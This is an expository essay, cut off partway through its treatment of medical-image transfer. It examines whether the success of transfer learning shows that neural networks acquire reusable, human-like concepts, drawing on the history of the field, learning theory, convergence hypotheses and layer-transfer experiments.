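# Transfer learning as evidence that neural networks acquire reusable, human-like concepts

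## Transfer learning and the argument that it reveals concepts

Transfer learning uses what a neural network learned on one task, the source, to improve its performance on another, the target. Most of the AI in wide use depends on it. Developers train a large network once, at great expense and on broad data, and then adapt it to particular jobs with far less data than those jobs would otherwise need. Some researchers infer from this success that the network must have learned something general, perhaps a set of concepts much like the ones people use.

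### Networks, features and transfer

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. For a photograph, the input numbers are the brightnesses of the pixels, and the output might be one score for each kind of object the network can classify. The network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers between the input and the output. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function that, roughly, passes on large sums and suppresses small ones. The next layer takes these outputs as its input.

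The weights are the adjustable part of the network, and they usually start out random. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's answers with the right ones and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, without anyone specifying what an individual neuron should respond to.

The layers learn to compute features, which are properties of the input that the network detects and passes on in its internal activity. A feature can be as simple as a vertical edge in one corner of a picture or as complex as the presence of a snout. Features seldom correspond to single neurons. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the usual view, in which the activity of a layer with a thousand neurons is a list of a thousand numbers that specifies a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction in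 that space. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the layer represents the feature. Such a space has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so a layer can represent many more features than it has neurons.

Suppose a bakery wants a camera at the till that can tell a croissant from a Danish pastry, but has only three hundred labelled photographs, far too few to train a large network from random weights. The bakery's programmer instead takes a network that somebody else has pretrained on a source task, classifying a million photographs of ordinary things. She replaces the last layer, whose outputs stood for categories such as dogs and teapots, with a new one that has an output for each pastry. She can then freeze the copied layers and train only the new one, or fine-tune the whole network by continuing to train every layer.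 Fine-tuning often identifies the pastries more accurately. But freezing is better for studying what the network learned on the source task, because frozen layers can contribute only that learning, while fine-tuning may overwrite it.

Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi published the first paper on transfer learning in 1976, in Croatian, in the proceedings of a symposium in Bled, Slovenia. Few people knew of it until Bozinovski (2020) described the work again in *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976*. Research on transfer resumed when interest in neural networks revived after 1986. In *Direct Transfer of Learned Information Among Neural Networks*, written with Jack Mostow and Candace Kamm, Pratt (1991) reported training speech-recognition networks up to ten times faster by starting from the weights of smaller networks that had learned parts of the task.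 Rich Caruana trained single networks on several tasks at once. In *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation*, Caruana (1994) drew on Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that networks should generalize better if they learn to represent the underlying regularities of a domain, which is close to the claim that networks acquire reusable concepts. Starting from a pretrained network later became the normal way to build an image classifier. Developers pretrain all of today's leading language models to predict the next piece of a text, then adapt them by further training.

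### The argument in four steps

The inference from transfer to human-like concepts has four steps:

1. Pretraining helps on the target task.
2. It helps because the network reuses features that it learned on the source task.
3. Those features are concepts, and not low-level statistics of the data.
4. The concepts are human-like.

These steps are easy to conflate. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a generally sceptical survey, Freiesleben (2023) reproduces a diagram of layers moving from one image network to another. The caption states that the success of transfer learning means the models "have learned general and reliable concepts", which goes from step 1 to step 3 in one sentence. In the main text, he concludes that networks cannot have learned only spurious features, meaning ones tied to the accidents of a single dataset, because such features would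 be no use on a new task. This claim is much weaker than the caption's and much easier to defend. He also looks to a different kind of evidence for the claim that any of the concepts are human.

Each step has a rival explanation, and someone can accept one step and get off at the next.

In step 1, "helps" may mean that the network ends up better at the target task, or only that it reaches the same performance sooner. Training changes the weights in small steps, so a network that happens to start near a good solution will reach it sooner, whether or not it carried over any knowledge from pretraining. On this view, pretraining only supplies a better starting point.

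The 1976 line of work shows how little is needed. The networks learned to recognize letters drawn on a grid of seven by five squares, and the experimenters counted how many corrections the teacher had to give. Learning E, F and T from scratch took 12. After the network had learned A, B and T, it took 3. Transfer could also hurt: A and B took 2 corrections from scratch, but 8 after E and F. Yet the network, as Bozinovski models it, has no layer in which to learn features. Each letter has one list of weights, with one weight per square. The program scores a picture against every list and picks the highest score. When it gets a letter wrong, it adds that letter's squares to the list for the right answer. For the network to call an E an E and not an F, the following must hold:

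(E·E) × n_E − (E·F) × n_F > s_F(E) − s_E(E)

Here E·F is the number of filled squares that the two letters share, E·E is the number of filled squares in E, n_E and n_F count the corrections given with each letter, and s_F(E) is the score that the list for F gives to a picture of an E before the second task begins. The left side depends only on the shapes of the letters and the number of corrections. Everything left over from the first task is a number on the right side. The network has a head start if that number is negative and a handicap if it is large and positive. So a system with no learned features to reuse can still show a fourfold saving in training time, and such a saving does not by itself justify step 2.

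The rival explanation at step 2 is that transfer may help because the copied weights are a suitable size for further training, rather than because of the features they compute. A trained network differs from a random one in its features, but also in its weight statistics, meaning the average and spread of the weights in each layer, whatever pattern they form. Pratt's 1992 paper, *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, gave early evidence that size matters. She found that networks started from unchanged copied weights ended with worse scores than networks started from random weights. Each neuron in the middle layer draws a boundary through the data, and Pratt argued that source training tends to leave some boundaries with very large weights. The learning rule moves such a boundary slowly, because every update includes the factor y(1 − y), where y is the neuron's output.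 Large weights push y towards 0 or 1, which brings the factor close to zero. In one small demonstration, the network with copied weights needed about 3,100 passes through the data and one with random weights needed about 600. When Pratt rescaled the copied weights first, 390 were enough.

Pratt then compared rescaled networks with randomly initialized ones on seven tasks, including vowel recognition with a switch from female to male speakers. The rescaled networks learned faster on six tasks and equally fast on the seventh, but reached the same final accuracy as the random ones. So the size of the transferred weights could determine whether transfer helped or hurt. These results don't establish that weight size alone produced the gain, because Pratt scaled each boundary's weights according to how well that boundary separated the new classes. That method can help only if some of the old boundaries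 were in useful places.

In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) devised a control that provided better evidence for reuse. In one experiment, some networks learned only to predict a steering direction from a single line of 32 pixels taken from a simulated road. Others also learned to report eight further facts, such as where the road's edges were and whether it had one lane or two. All nine outputs shared one layer. The nine-task networks made about 16 percent less steering error than the best kind of network trained on steering alone, though both saw the same pictures.

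Caruana worried that the advantage might come from side effects of the extra outputs, which add noise to the training and change the effective speed of learning in the first layer. Either could be beneficial. So he shuffled the answers to the extra tasks at random among the pictures. The network still had nine outputs with the same spread of answers, but the answers to the extra tasks no longer had anything to do with the road in view. The advantage disappeared. To address the possibility that extra tasks help by using up a network's spare capacity, he also tried single-task networks of many sizes. He found that the benefit came from information in the related tasks. His networks learned their tasks at the same time, so the result bears on pretraining only by analogy. Experiments that copy layers out of trained image networks directly test learning one task after another.

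Caruana's result also shows that step 2 falls far short of establishing step 3. A feature that marks a jump in brightness at a certain pixel would help with steering, finding edges and counting lanes, but no one would call it the concept of a road. Photographs of all subjects share low-level statistics such as edges and typical colours, and texts on all subjects share word frequencies. Beckmann and Queloz describe the deflationary view of language models, on which the models merely contain an enormous tally of which words follow which, so that "the best pet is a" leads to "dog" more often than to "cat". Such a tally would be useful for many language tasks.

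General computational routines are another candidate. A procedure for copying an earlier item, or for working out a rule from a few examples, helps with almost any kind of sequence and doesn't involve a concept of dogs, roads or any other particular thing. Beckmann and Queloz reject the deflationary view as a general account, but they hold that crude and sophisticated mechanisms coexist within one model. If that's right, the question at step 3 has to be answered separately for each task and each feature.

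Networks may still form concepts, many of which are foreign to us. Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could use shape, which more or less defines the two classes, or shoelaces, which people also use. It could also use an incidental feature of the photographs, such as the background, or a fine texture that sweaters really do have but people ignore. The texture is the troublesome case because it is general and reliable. It could transfer very well to other clothing tasks, and steps 1 to 3 could all be true of it.

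Freiesleben thinks networks do use such features. He points to adversarial examples, inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network changes its answer, for example from "panda" to "gibbon". Following Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, he takes these as a sign that networks pick up truly predictive cues that humans don't use. He speculates that there are many more useful concepts of this kind than human ones.

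Others are more hopeful, at least about language models. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) argues that a model trained only to predict text can form representations with central properties of human concepts, because much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two systems can arrange their internal representations in similar ways while being sensitive to different properties of the input. Similar structure therefore gives some support to step 4, but it cannot replace checking which cases the network groups together.

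### What it takes to have a concept

Steps 3 and 4 depend on what "concept" means. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, so Freiesleben starts from what they do. A concept applies to some things and not to others, and it covers instances that differ, as the concept of a metro covers both Munich's and London's. It also gives whoever has it certain abilities. For example, a child who has the concept of addition can solve moderately hard sums she has never seen. Freiesleben therefore holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when an instance appears, and removing or altering it changes how the network handles that concept.

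Beckmann and Queloz set out a longer list of tests and apply it to a feature that Adly Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature became active in response to text references to the Golden Gate Bridge, under many descriptions and in many languages, and to pictures of it. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge, which rules out a broader feature for bridges or famous landmarks. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, which shows that the feature affects behaviour and is more than a by-product.

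The last test is whether the feature can be misapplied, as a concept can. A thermometer-like correlate of a bridge would only rise and fall, and none of its activations would count as a mistake. On one family of theories, an internal state has the function of representing X if a selection process kept it because it tracked X, so activating it for something else is an error. Training is arguably such a process. This test is the most disputed because it depends on a theory of meaning as well as an experiment.

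Something that passes all these tests is a concept, but not necessarily a human-like one. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, which is a weak requirement. A stricter standard is more useful for the fourth step. The network should sort cases much as people do, including unusual ones. A network might apply "wolf" correctly to nearly every wolf in its training pictures and still fail to recognize a wolf indoors.

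None of this needs to be all or nothing. Freiesleben's child may add positive numbers without trouble and go wrong with negative ones, and it would be odd to insist that she either has the concept or lacks it. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, turn the point into a formula. They are psychologists writing about human minds, against Jerry Fodor's thesis that nearly all concepts are innate, but their measure applies to any learner:

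degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information, in bits, needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is the part that the learner must still get from outside to use it. One illustration is a set of word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, about 587,000 bits, but possess it to very different degrees. An ordinary one has a keyboard, and the typist must supply almost all the information. Another has nineteen unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, and the user must supply only their order, which is about 57 bits. A third has a button for every sentence. It needs tens of thousands of bits from the user, but still contains more than nine-tenths of the information.

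The formula fits transfer learning fairly well. Rule and Piantadosi suggest estimating R(c) from the number of examples a learner needs. If the bakery's pretrained network learns to recognize croissants from thirty photographs, and an untrained one would need thousands, then R is lower for the pretrained network because it already had some of the information it needed. But R measures only the amount of information, not its content. The pretrained network's advantage might come from a grasp of shape, from a texture, or from weights that happened to be a convenient starting point.

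Transfer can be evidence for concepts only if having a concept is different from transferring, so that either could occur without the other. If a concept were defined as whatever transfers, the argument would be circular. Step 3 would follow from step 2 by definition, and no experiment could find reused features that were not concepts, which are what the rival explanations describe. On a slightly looser definition, where anything carried over counts, even the leftover scores in the 1976 letter network would qualify. The tests above keep transfer and concepts separate. Researchers found and tested the bridge feature without training the model on a second task, and a feature that transfers perfectly could fail every test.

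### Why the answer matters for AI safety

People instruct AI systems in words, and an instruction works as intended only if the system's categories are close to the ones the words express. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that humans and machines must share concepts before they can share values. Its examples include a classifier that attached the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves, and a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian and, as the paper describes it, had no concept of someone crossing a road away from a crosswalk. A rule to protect pedestrians would not have covered her. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) analyses a machine that infers what people want from what they do, and shows that it can be systematically wrong about their values if it ignores the concepts they were acting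 on. Oversight also depends on shared concepts, and *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) calls matching human concepts to machine representations a central challenge for interpretable AI. For example, an overseer who watches an internal feature labelled "deception" is protected only if the feature covers what people mean by deception, including forms of it that were not in the data used to find the feature.

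## Theory: what two tasks must share for transfer to work

Extra tasks helped Caruana's steering network only when their answers were related to the road. Statisticians have since calculated, for much simpler networks, how much two tasks must have in common for transfer to work and how many training examples the overlap saves. These networks are too simple to recognize images, but the calculations are exact enough to show what a successful transfer proves and what it leaves open.

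### The shared-feature model

Suppose each input x is a list of d numbers, and each task asks for a prediction of one number y. All the tasks rely on the same k features, where k is much smaller than d:

y = w_t · (Bx)

B is a table with k rows and d columns. Each row contains the weights for computing one feature as a weighted sum of the inputs, so Bx is a list of k feature values. Task t has its own list of k weights, w_t, and the dot means multiplying each feature value by its weight and adding the results. In the bakery's network, B corresponds to the frozen layers and w_t to the new last layer.

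Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analysed the obvious way to train such a system. The learner fits B and all the w_t together, using T source tasks with n examples each. It then freezes B and fits a new list of weights to m examples of the target task. If the data contain random noise with variance σ², the expected error on the target, over and above the noise itself, is at most about

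σ² × (dk/(nT) + k/m)

This leaves out constants and a logarithmic factor. Both terms follow a rule of thumb for linear prediction: error is roughly the number of unknowns divided by the number of examples. B contains dk unknowns, and all nT source examples help to estimate them. The target weights add k unknowns, which only the m target examples help to estimate. A learner with no source tasks has to estimate d unknowns from m examples, so its error is about σ² × d/m.

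With d = 1,000 inputs, k = 10 features, and 100 source tasks of 10,000 examples each, the first term is 10,000/1,000,000, or 0.01. With 100 target examples, the second term is 10/100, or 0.1, so the total is 0.11σ². A learner starting from scratch would need about 9,100 target examples to do as well. More source data would barely help, because it can only reduce the first term.

Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) reached a similar result at the same time in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*. They also proved lower limits on how much data any method needs to learn the shared features.

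The bound holds only if the source tasks are diverse. If one of the ten features is irrelevant to all 100 source tasks, no amount of source data will reveal it, and a target task that depends on it gets no help. Du and colleagues therefore require the source tasks' weights to cover all k directions about equally. They also average over target tasks that favour no particular direction. For a single unfavourable target task, the first term can be up to k times larger, which would raise it from 0.01 to 0.1 in the example. *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) achieves essentially this larger rate, dk²/(nT) + k/m, with gradient descent, the kind of step-by-step weight adjustment used to train real networks.

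*The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) considers a set of tasks that all depend on one feature, except for a single task that depends on another. When each task has plenty of examples, the squared error in locating the shared features is about d/(λnT), where λ measures how strongly the tasks as a whole use the weakest feature. With the numbers above, λ is 1/100 and the squared error is about 0.1. If half the tasks had used each feature, the error would have been about 0.002. The one unusual task would also have had an error of about 0.1 if trained alone, so the other 99 tasks did not help to find its feature.

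The size of a pretraining dataset is a poor guide to what a network has learned. A network trained on a million photographs could have excellent features for telling dogs apart but a very poor estimate of some property that mattered for only one category.

### Why transfer does not pick out particular concepts

It's tempting to read the ten rows of B as ten concepts. But many different tables fit the data equally well. Let R be any rotation of the k-dimensional space of features. Replace B by RB and every w_t by Rw_t, and

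(Rw_t) · (RBx) = w_t · (Bx)

The two sides are equal because applying the same rotation to two lists of numbers preserves their lengths and the angle between them, and their dot product depends only on these. Every prediction on the source and target tasks therefore stays the same.

A network might have two features, f for how furry an animal is and l for how large. A crude bear detector might compute 3f + l. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the features to (f + l)/√2 and (l − f)/√2. The weights 3 and 1 become 4/√2 and −2/√2, and the sum is still 3f + l. Furriness is a feature in the first version of the network, while both features in the second are mixtures that nobody has a word for. A transfer experiment would give the two versions identical scores. It can show only that the target task depends on some direction within the space that the source tasks made available.

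Some direction in the rotated network's space still corresponds to furriness, but the space contains infinitely many other directions, and the transfer result gives no reason to prefer furriness to any of them. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) contrasts methods that treat rotated representations as equivalent with dictionary learning, which breaks a network's activity into many candidate features and assumes that only a few are present in any one input. This assumption favours the original version, because a rabbit, which is furry but not large, has one non-zero feature there and two in the rotated version. The assumption may well be a good one, but it doesn't follow from the transfer result.

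Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) show in *Beyond Task Success* that the point applies to more than rotations. Any reversible recoding of a network's features, however complicated, leaves them equally useful as long as it is the same for every input and the next learner is free to undo it. The result changes when the recoding varies between inputs. In an experiment with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, they recoded each image's features differently, and the score for reuse fell from 0.41 to 0.015. Undoing the recoding restored the score to 0.41, so the information was still present, but no single rule could decode it for every image.

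This makes transfer some evidence for step 3. A concept has to apply across different appearances, and if one simple rule on top of frozen layers succeeds at the target task, those layers encode the relevant property consistently. A concept requires that consistency, but a texture that people ignore could also be encoded consistently.

Rescaling the features can matter when there are few target examples. Multiplying a row of B by ten and dividing the matching weight by ten changes no prediction, so with unlimited target data it makes no difference. With few examples, many lists of weights fit equally well, and a common way to choose among them is to prefer small weights, measured by the sum of their squares. The enlarged feature now needs a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, so it adds only 0.01 to that sum instead of 1, and the learner will rely on it much more. Du and colleagues use this to explain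 how pretraining can help even when nothing limits the number of features, because those that were useful on the source tasks come out larger and the target learner therefore uses them first.

Scale therefore acts as an inductive bias that reflects how heavily the source tasks relied on each direction. It still doesn't identify concepts, because rotating the enlarged features along with their weights doesn't change the sum of squares, and a direction used heavily on earlier tasks need not represent a kind or a property.

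Meng and colleagues' experiments show how much such differences can matter when examples are scarce. They compared nine pairs of networks whose source performance differed by only 0.004 on average. One network in each pair had extra training to preserve distinctions that later tasks might need, and it scored 0.17 higher on new tasks with few examples. On a related set of new tasks, the advantage was again 0.17 with few examples but only 0.02 with all of them, and the smaller difference could have been due to chance. A network's accuracy on its source task is therefore weak evidence about which features it has learned, and a transfer test with abundant target data can hide the difference.

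### What fine-tuning adds

Frozen layers keep their features as they were. Fine-tuning can alter them, and two theories from 2026 describe how.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, studied a network in which each input has its own path to the output. The coefficient that the network gives to an input is, in essence, the product of a first-layer weight and an output weight. Before fine-tuning, the experimenter resets the output weights to a fixed size γ. Many sets of coefficients would then fit the target examples perfectly, and the theory identifies the set that training arrives at. Training behaves as if using each input had a price, which is lower the larger the quantity

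s_i = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b_i/c)²)) + γ²

Here b_i is the coefficient that input i received in pretraining, and c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining. The number λ (unrelated to the λ above) lies between −1 and 1 and is negative if the first layer started with smaller weights than the second.

When c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0, an input with a pretrained coefficient of 1 has s ≈ 2.02, while one that pretraining did not use has s = 0.04. For very small coefficients, the penalty is inversely proportional to s, so it is about fifty times smaller for the familiar input. If γ is 3 instead, the two values of s are 11.02 and 9.04, and the familiar input's advantage almost disappears.

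In this model, weight statistics and feature reuse interact, although the previous section presented them as rival explanations. The b_i contain the learned pattern, while c, λ and γ are only sizes that determine how much fine-tuning uses it. So if rescaling a pretrained network improves transfer, that doesn't show that its features were irrelevant. The rescaling may have allowed the network to reuse them, and the same may be true of Pratt's rescaled networks.

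Anguita and colleagues also found a trade-off. Settings that make fine-tuning depend strongly on pretraining tend to stop the network from developing its features further. Giving the earlier layers smaller initial weights reduces this trade-off, and the network can then favour its pretrained features while selecting only a few of them. This works best when the target task needs only some of those features. The same settings affected performance in image networks and in small language-model-style networks doing modular arithmetic.

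In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) constructed a case where the target task needs a feature that pretraining never supplied. The correct answer is a sum of contributions from several features, and the pretrained network has a neuron for every one except the last. It also has a spare neuron with tiny random weights. When the output weights adjust much faster than the rest, each neuron's weight vector turns at a speed inversely proportional to the square of its length. If the spare neuron's vector is one hundredth as long as the others, it turns ten thousand times as fast and can settle on the missing feature before the others have noticeably moved.

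They proved that the number of examples this requires grows only in proportion to d, however many features the network already has. The same number of examples is not enough for a network that starts from random weights. The proof assumes idealized random inputs and features at right angles to each other, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often.

It still complicates step 2. Suppose the bakery fine-tunes its whole network and later finds a feature for the spiral of dough in a Danish pastry. Pretraining may have made that feature learnable from three hundred photographs even if the pretrained network had nothing like it. The network would then have benefited from transfer, but it would have learned the concept, if it is one, from the bakery's own photographs.

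### Would separate learners arrive at the same concepts?

Since transfer fits many ways of dividing up a space of features, some researchers look for a reason why learners would settle on the same division anyway. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which comes from research on AI alignment, offers one. It makes three claims:

1. A system affects distant things only through a small amount of information about it.
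2. The summaries that contain this information are the concepts people ordinarily use.
3. A wide variety of learners, neural networks among them, will come to use roughly the same summaries.

The standard illustration is a gas, modeled as a huge number of balls in a box. Collisions magnify any uncertainty about the balls' positions until no one can usefully predict where a particular ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box remain known, and they are enough to predict the push on a piston. Proponents have also tested the first claim on artificial networks of randomly connected variables. Two distant regions of 110 variables each were related through only three to ten dimensions. This supports the first claim but can't support the second, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

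The first claim closely resembles the shared-feature model, which has few features and many inputs, and it has the same limitation. For a simple gas, energy, number of particles and volume carry the same information as temperature, pressure and volume. A physicist who thinks in the first set of terms would agree on every prediction with one who thinks in the second.

Proponents reply that the available abstractions are discrete. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but no other natural concept is almost the same as "tree". They point out that people can learn what a word means from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the candidate meanings formed a continuum. On this view, a learner's goals only influence which of the available abstractions it picks.

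The idea that each subject has a single correct set of abstractions is hardest to reconcile with evidence from human cultures. Traditional Micronesian navigators keep track of a reference island, sometimes an imaginary one, as it moves against the stars. Western anthropologists took it for a place to shelter in an emergency, although both groups had the same kind of brain and were thinking about the same ocean. Cases like this are compatible with a weaker version of the idea, in which there is a limited number of useful abstractions and ours are among them. The weaker version is more plausible, but for step 4 it only supports the expectation that some of a network's concepts will match ours, and researchers would still have to find out which.

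A 2026 variant, the convergent abstraction hypothesis, holds that learners with similar data and a similar need to compress it will often form similar abstractions, but may stop doing so if the architecture or the training changes. The world alone therefore does not determine which abstractions form. The hypothesis is modeled on evolution, in which sharks and dolphins developed similar bodies because both need to swim fast, while squid hunt in the same water but look very different, partly because they have no spine. Image networks seem to fit this picture, since they agree with people on ordinary photographs but not on adversarial ones.

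The two hypotheses make the same predictions for networks trained in similar ways on similar data, as most of the networks compared so far have been. Their predictions differ when conditions change. If the convergent version is right, a concept that matches ours in testing might no longer match after further training, and evidence for step 4 would hold only under conditions like those of the test.

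### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a measurable version in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, they check which inputs each network places close together. For a picture, they might list its ten nearest neighbours in an image network, then the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model, and count how many appear on both lists.

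They compared 78 image networks and found that those that transferred better to a range of new tasks were also more similar to one another. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more closely with image networks. This agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. With the roughly one thousand picture–caption pairs in the experiment, chance agreement would be about 0.01.

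Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best available one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world in which every picture and every text captures an event completely. Certain learners trained to tell which observations occur together end up with a representation f such that, up to a constant,

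f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

The right side measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. In the idealized world, this is the same for pictures and text, so both kinds of learner arrive at the same products. But the left side is a product of two lists, and rotating both lists together doesn't change it, so even perfect convergence of this sort would give two networks the same arrangement of inputs but not necessarily the same individual features.

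The argument is also a reason not to infer human-like concepts too quickly. Huh and colleagues found that arranging colours by how often they appear together in photographs produces a layout much like the one in human perception, and that colour words in language models form a similar layout. But pixel colours are very low-level data statistics, so a human-like arrangement can emerge without anything that would pass the tests for a concept.

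Later work has measured less convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons larger networks can look more alike than they are. Some similarity measures give unrelated representations a positive score, which rises with the number of neurons. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances to score high by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption belonged to which picture, repeating the whole analysis, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

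The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one popular measure, which compares all the inputs' similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared nearest neighbours. The networks increasingly matched in which inputs they placed close together, but not in how close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in how local they are, so the contrast may not simply be between local and global agreement.

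Other results narrow the claim further. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) finds that the link between better language models and closer agreement with vision weakens for more recent models. It also illustrates how coarse the agreement can be. Given a picture of a car, an image network may retrieve a car in the same pose, while a language model retrieves a caption about the same make in any pose. These match coarsely because both are about cars. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with one another and reports an average similarity of 0.61 for trained models and 0.86 for untrained ones with random weights. Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from their shared architecture, and shuffling the inputs would not remove it. Comparisons between pictures and captions are less affected, because the two networks receive completely different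 numbers as input.

Agreement across media is the best support this line of work gives to step 3, because a photograph of a beach and a sentence describing it share no pixel colours or word frequencies. If two separately trained networks both place the beach near other beaches, their agreement probably reflects the subject matter. So far, the evidence supports broad similarities of subject but not a set of distinct concepts.

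Philosophical critics doubt that agreement between networks reveals what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that high similarity scores may reflect spurious correlations unless something else determines what a representation is about. A state that responds to horses, and to cows on dark nights, might mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it might mean "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Two networks could share both the state and its ambiguity. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations line up across media but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing that representations cannot converge on events in the world because those events are not themselves representations.

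Nearly all these comparisons are between one network and another, which makes them hard to use as evidence for step 4. When they compare image networks with language networks, the networks may agree because both learned from human selections, since people wrote the text, took the photographs and often chose the labels. That would make some human-like categories more likely, as the convergent abstraction hypothesis suggests. But two networks can both group beaches together and still make the same mistake about a beach covered in snow.

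## What pretrained image networks pass on

Image networks allow direct tests of step 2, the claim that transfer works because the target task reuses features from the source task. Researchers can copy only some layers, freeze the copied layers, replace trained weights with random numbers of the same size, or jumble the pixels in the target pictures. Four studies between 2014 and 2022 used these methods on networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. Their conclusions seem to conflict, but the studies tested different kinds of network on very different amounts of data.

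### Swapping layers between halves of ImageNet

Most image networks of the 2010s were convolutional. Each layer applies a set of small filters, which are grids of weights a few pixels wide, at every position in the picture. Whatever the network's task, the first layer nearly always learns Gabor filters, which detect stripes of a certain width and angle, and filters that detect blobs of colour. The last layer is specific to the task by design. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, wanted to know where between the first and last layers the features stop being general.

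Yosinski and colleagues (2014) randomly divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, into halves A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of the A network, for every n from 1 to 7, and froze them. They added new layers with random weights on top and trained only those on B. If the resulting network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general enough for B.

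A hybrid that did worse would be harder to interpret. Its copied features might be too specialized for the classes in A, or the new upper layers might fail to fit the frozen lower ones, because neurons in neighbouring layers adjust to each other during training. To separate these causes, Yosinski's team ran a control in which they copied the first n layers of the B network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B again. The original upper layers had already worked with these features on the same task, so any loss of accuracy had to come from breaking the links between layers. Any further loss in the A-to-B hybrid was due to specialization.

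A network trained normally on B classified 62.5 percent of new photographs correctly. In the control, cutting after layer 1 or 2 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting after layer 4 or 5 reduced it most. Cutting after layer 6 or 7 reduced it only slightly, apparently because one or two layers are easy to relearn. In the A-to-B hybrids, the first two layers transferred almost perfectly, the third slightly less well, and layers 4 to 7 clearly worse. Broken links between layers therefore explained most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specialization explained most of it at layers 6 and 7. Without the control, the loss at the middle layers would have looked like specialization too.

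The random split was an easy test because it made A and B alike. ImageNet has 13 kinds of cat, from tabbies to cheetahs, and each half received about six or seven of them, so a feature learned for lynxes could help with leopards. Yosinski and colleagues therefore also split ImageNet into 551 classes of man-made things and 449 classes of natural things. Copying seven layers now lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split. The later layers evidently compute features that depend on subject matter, as one would expect if they represented kinds of things. But man-made and natural things also differ in their outlines, surfaces and usual backgrounds, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences the features track.

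The researchers also froze layers with random, untrained weights. One or two such layers cut accuracy sharply, and with three or more the network did little better than guessing. Even features from the dissimilar half of ImageNet were more useful than random ones. This baseline mattered because Jarrett and colleagues had reported in 2009 that random filters worked almost as well as trained ones in small networks. The comparison shows that frozen layers in a deeper network need training to be useful. It doesn't establish whether trained layers helped because of their features or their weight statistics, since the random weights differed in both. The network with three random layers also failed to train properly, and other settings might have fixed this.

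The fine-tuned networks gave better evidence on this point. A-to-B networks whose copied layers kept learning were more accurate than networks trained only on B, by 1.6 percentage points on average and by 2.1 when at least five layers came from A. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because networks copied back to their own task and fine-tuned for just as long did not show it, and the A-to-B networks beat them by 1.4 points. The average and spread of the starting weights probably don't explain it either, since both groups started from trained weights, and training on two random halves of the same collection should produce similar averages and spreads. The remaining advantage probably came from what the networks had learned from the photographs in A.

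### Medical images and the size of the weights

By the late 2010s, medical researchers routinely started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, although medical images look very different from the everyday photographs in that dataset. An X-ray has no central object in front of a background, and the diagnosis may depend on a small white patch. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) examined how much the pretraining helped.

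Their main dataset had about 250,000 photographs of retinas, graded for diabetic eye disease. They scored each network by how often it rated a randomly chosen eye that needed a specialist above a randomly chosen eye that didn't. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, scored 96.7 percent with pretraining and 96.4 percent without. A network about one-twentieth its size scored 95.8 percent either way. On chest X-rays, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score for two conditions and lowered it for three, never by much more than a point.

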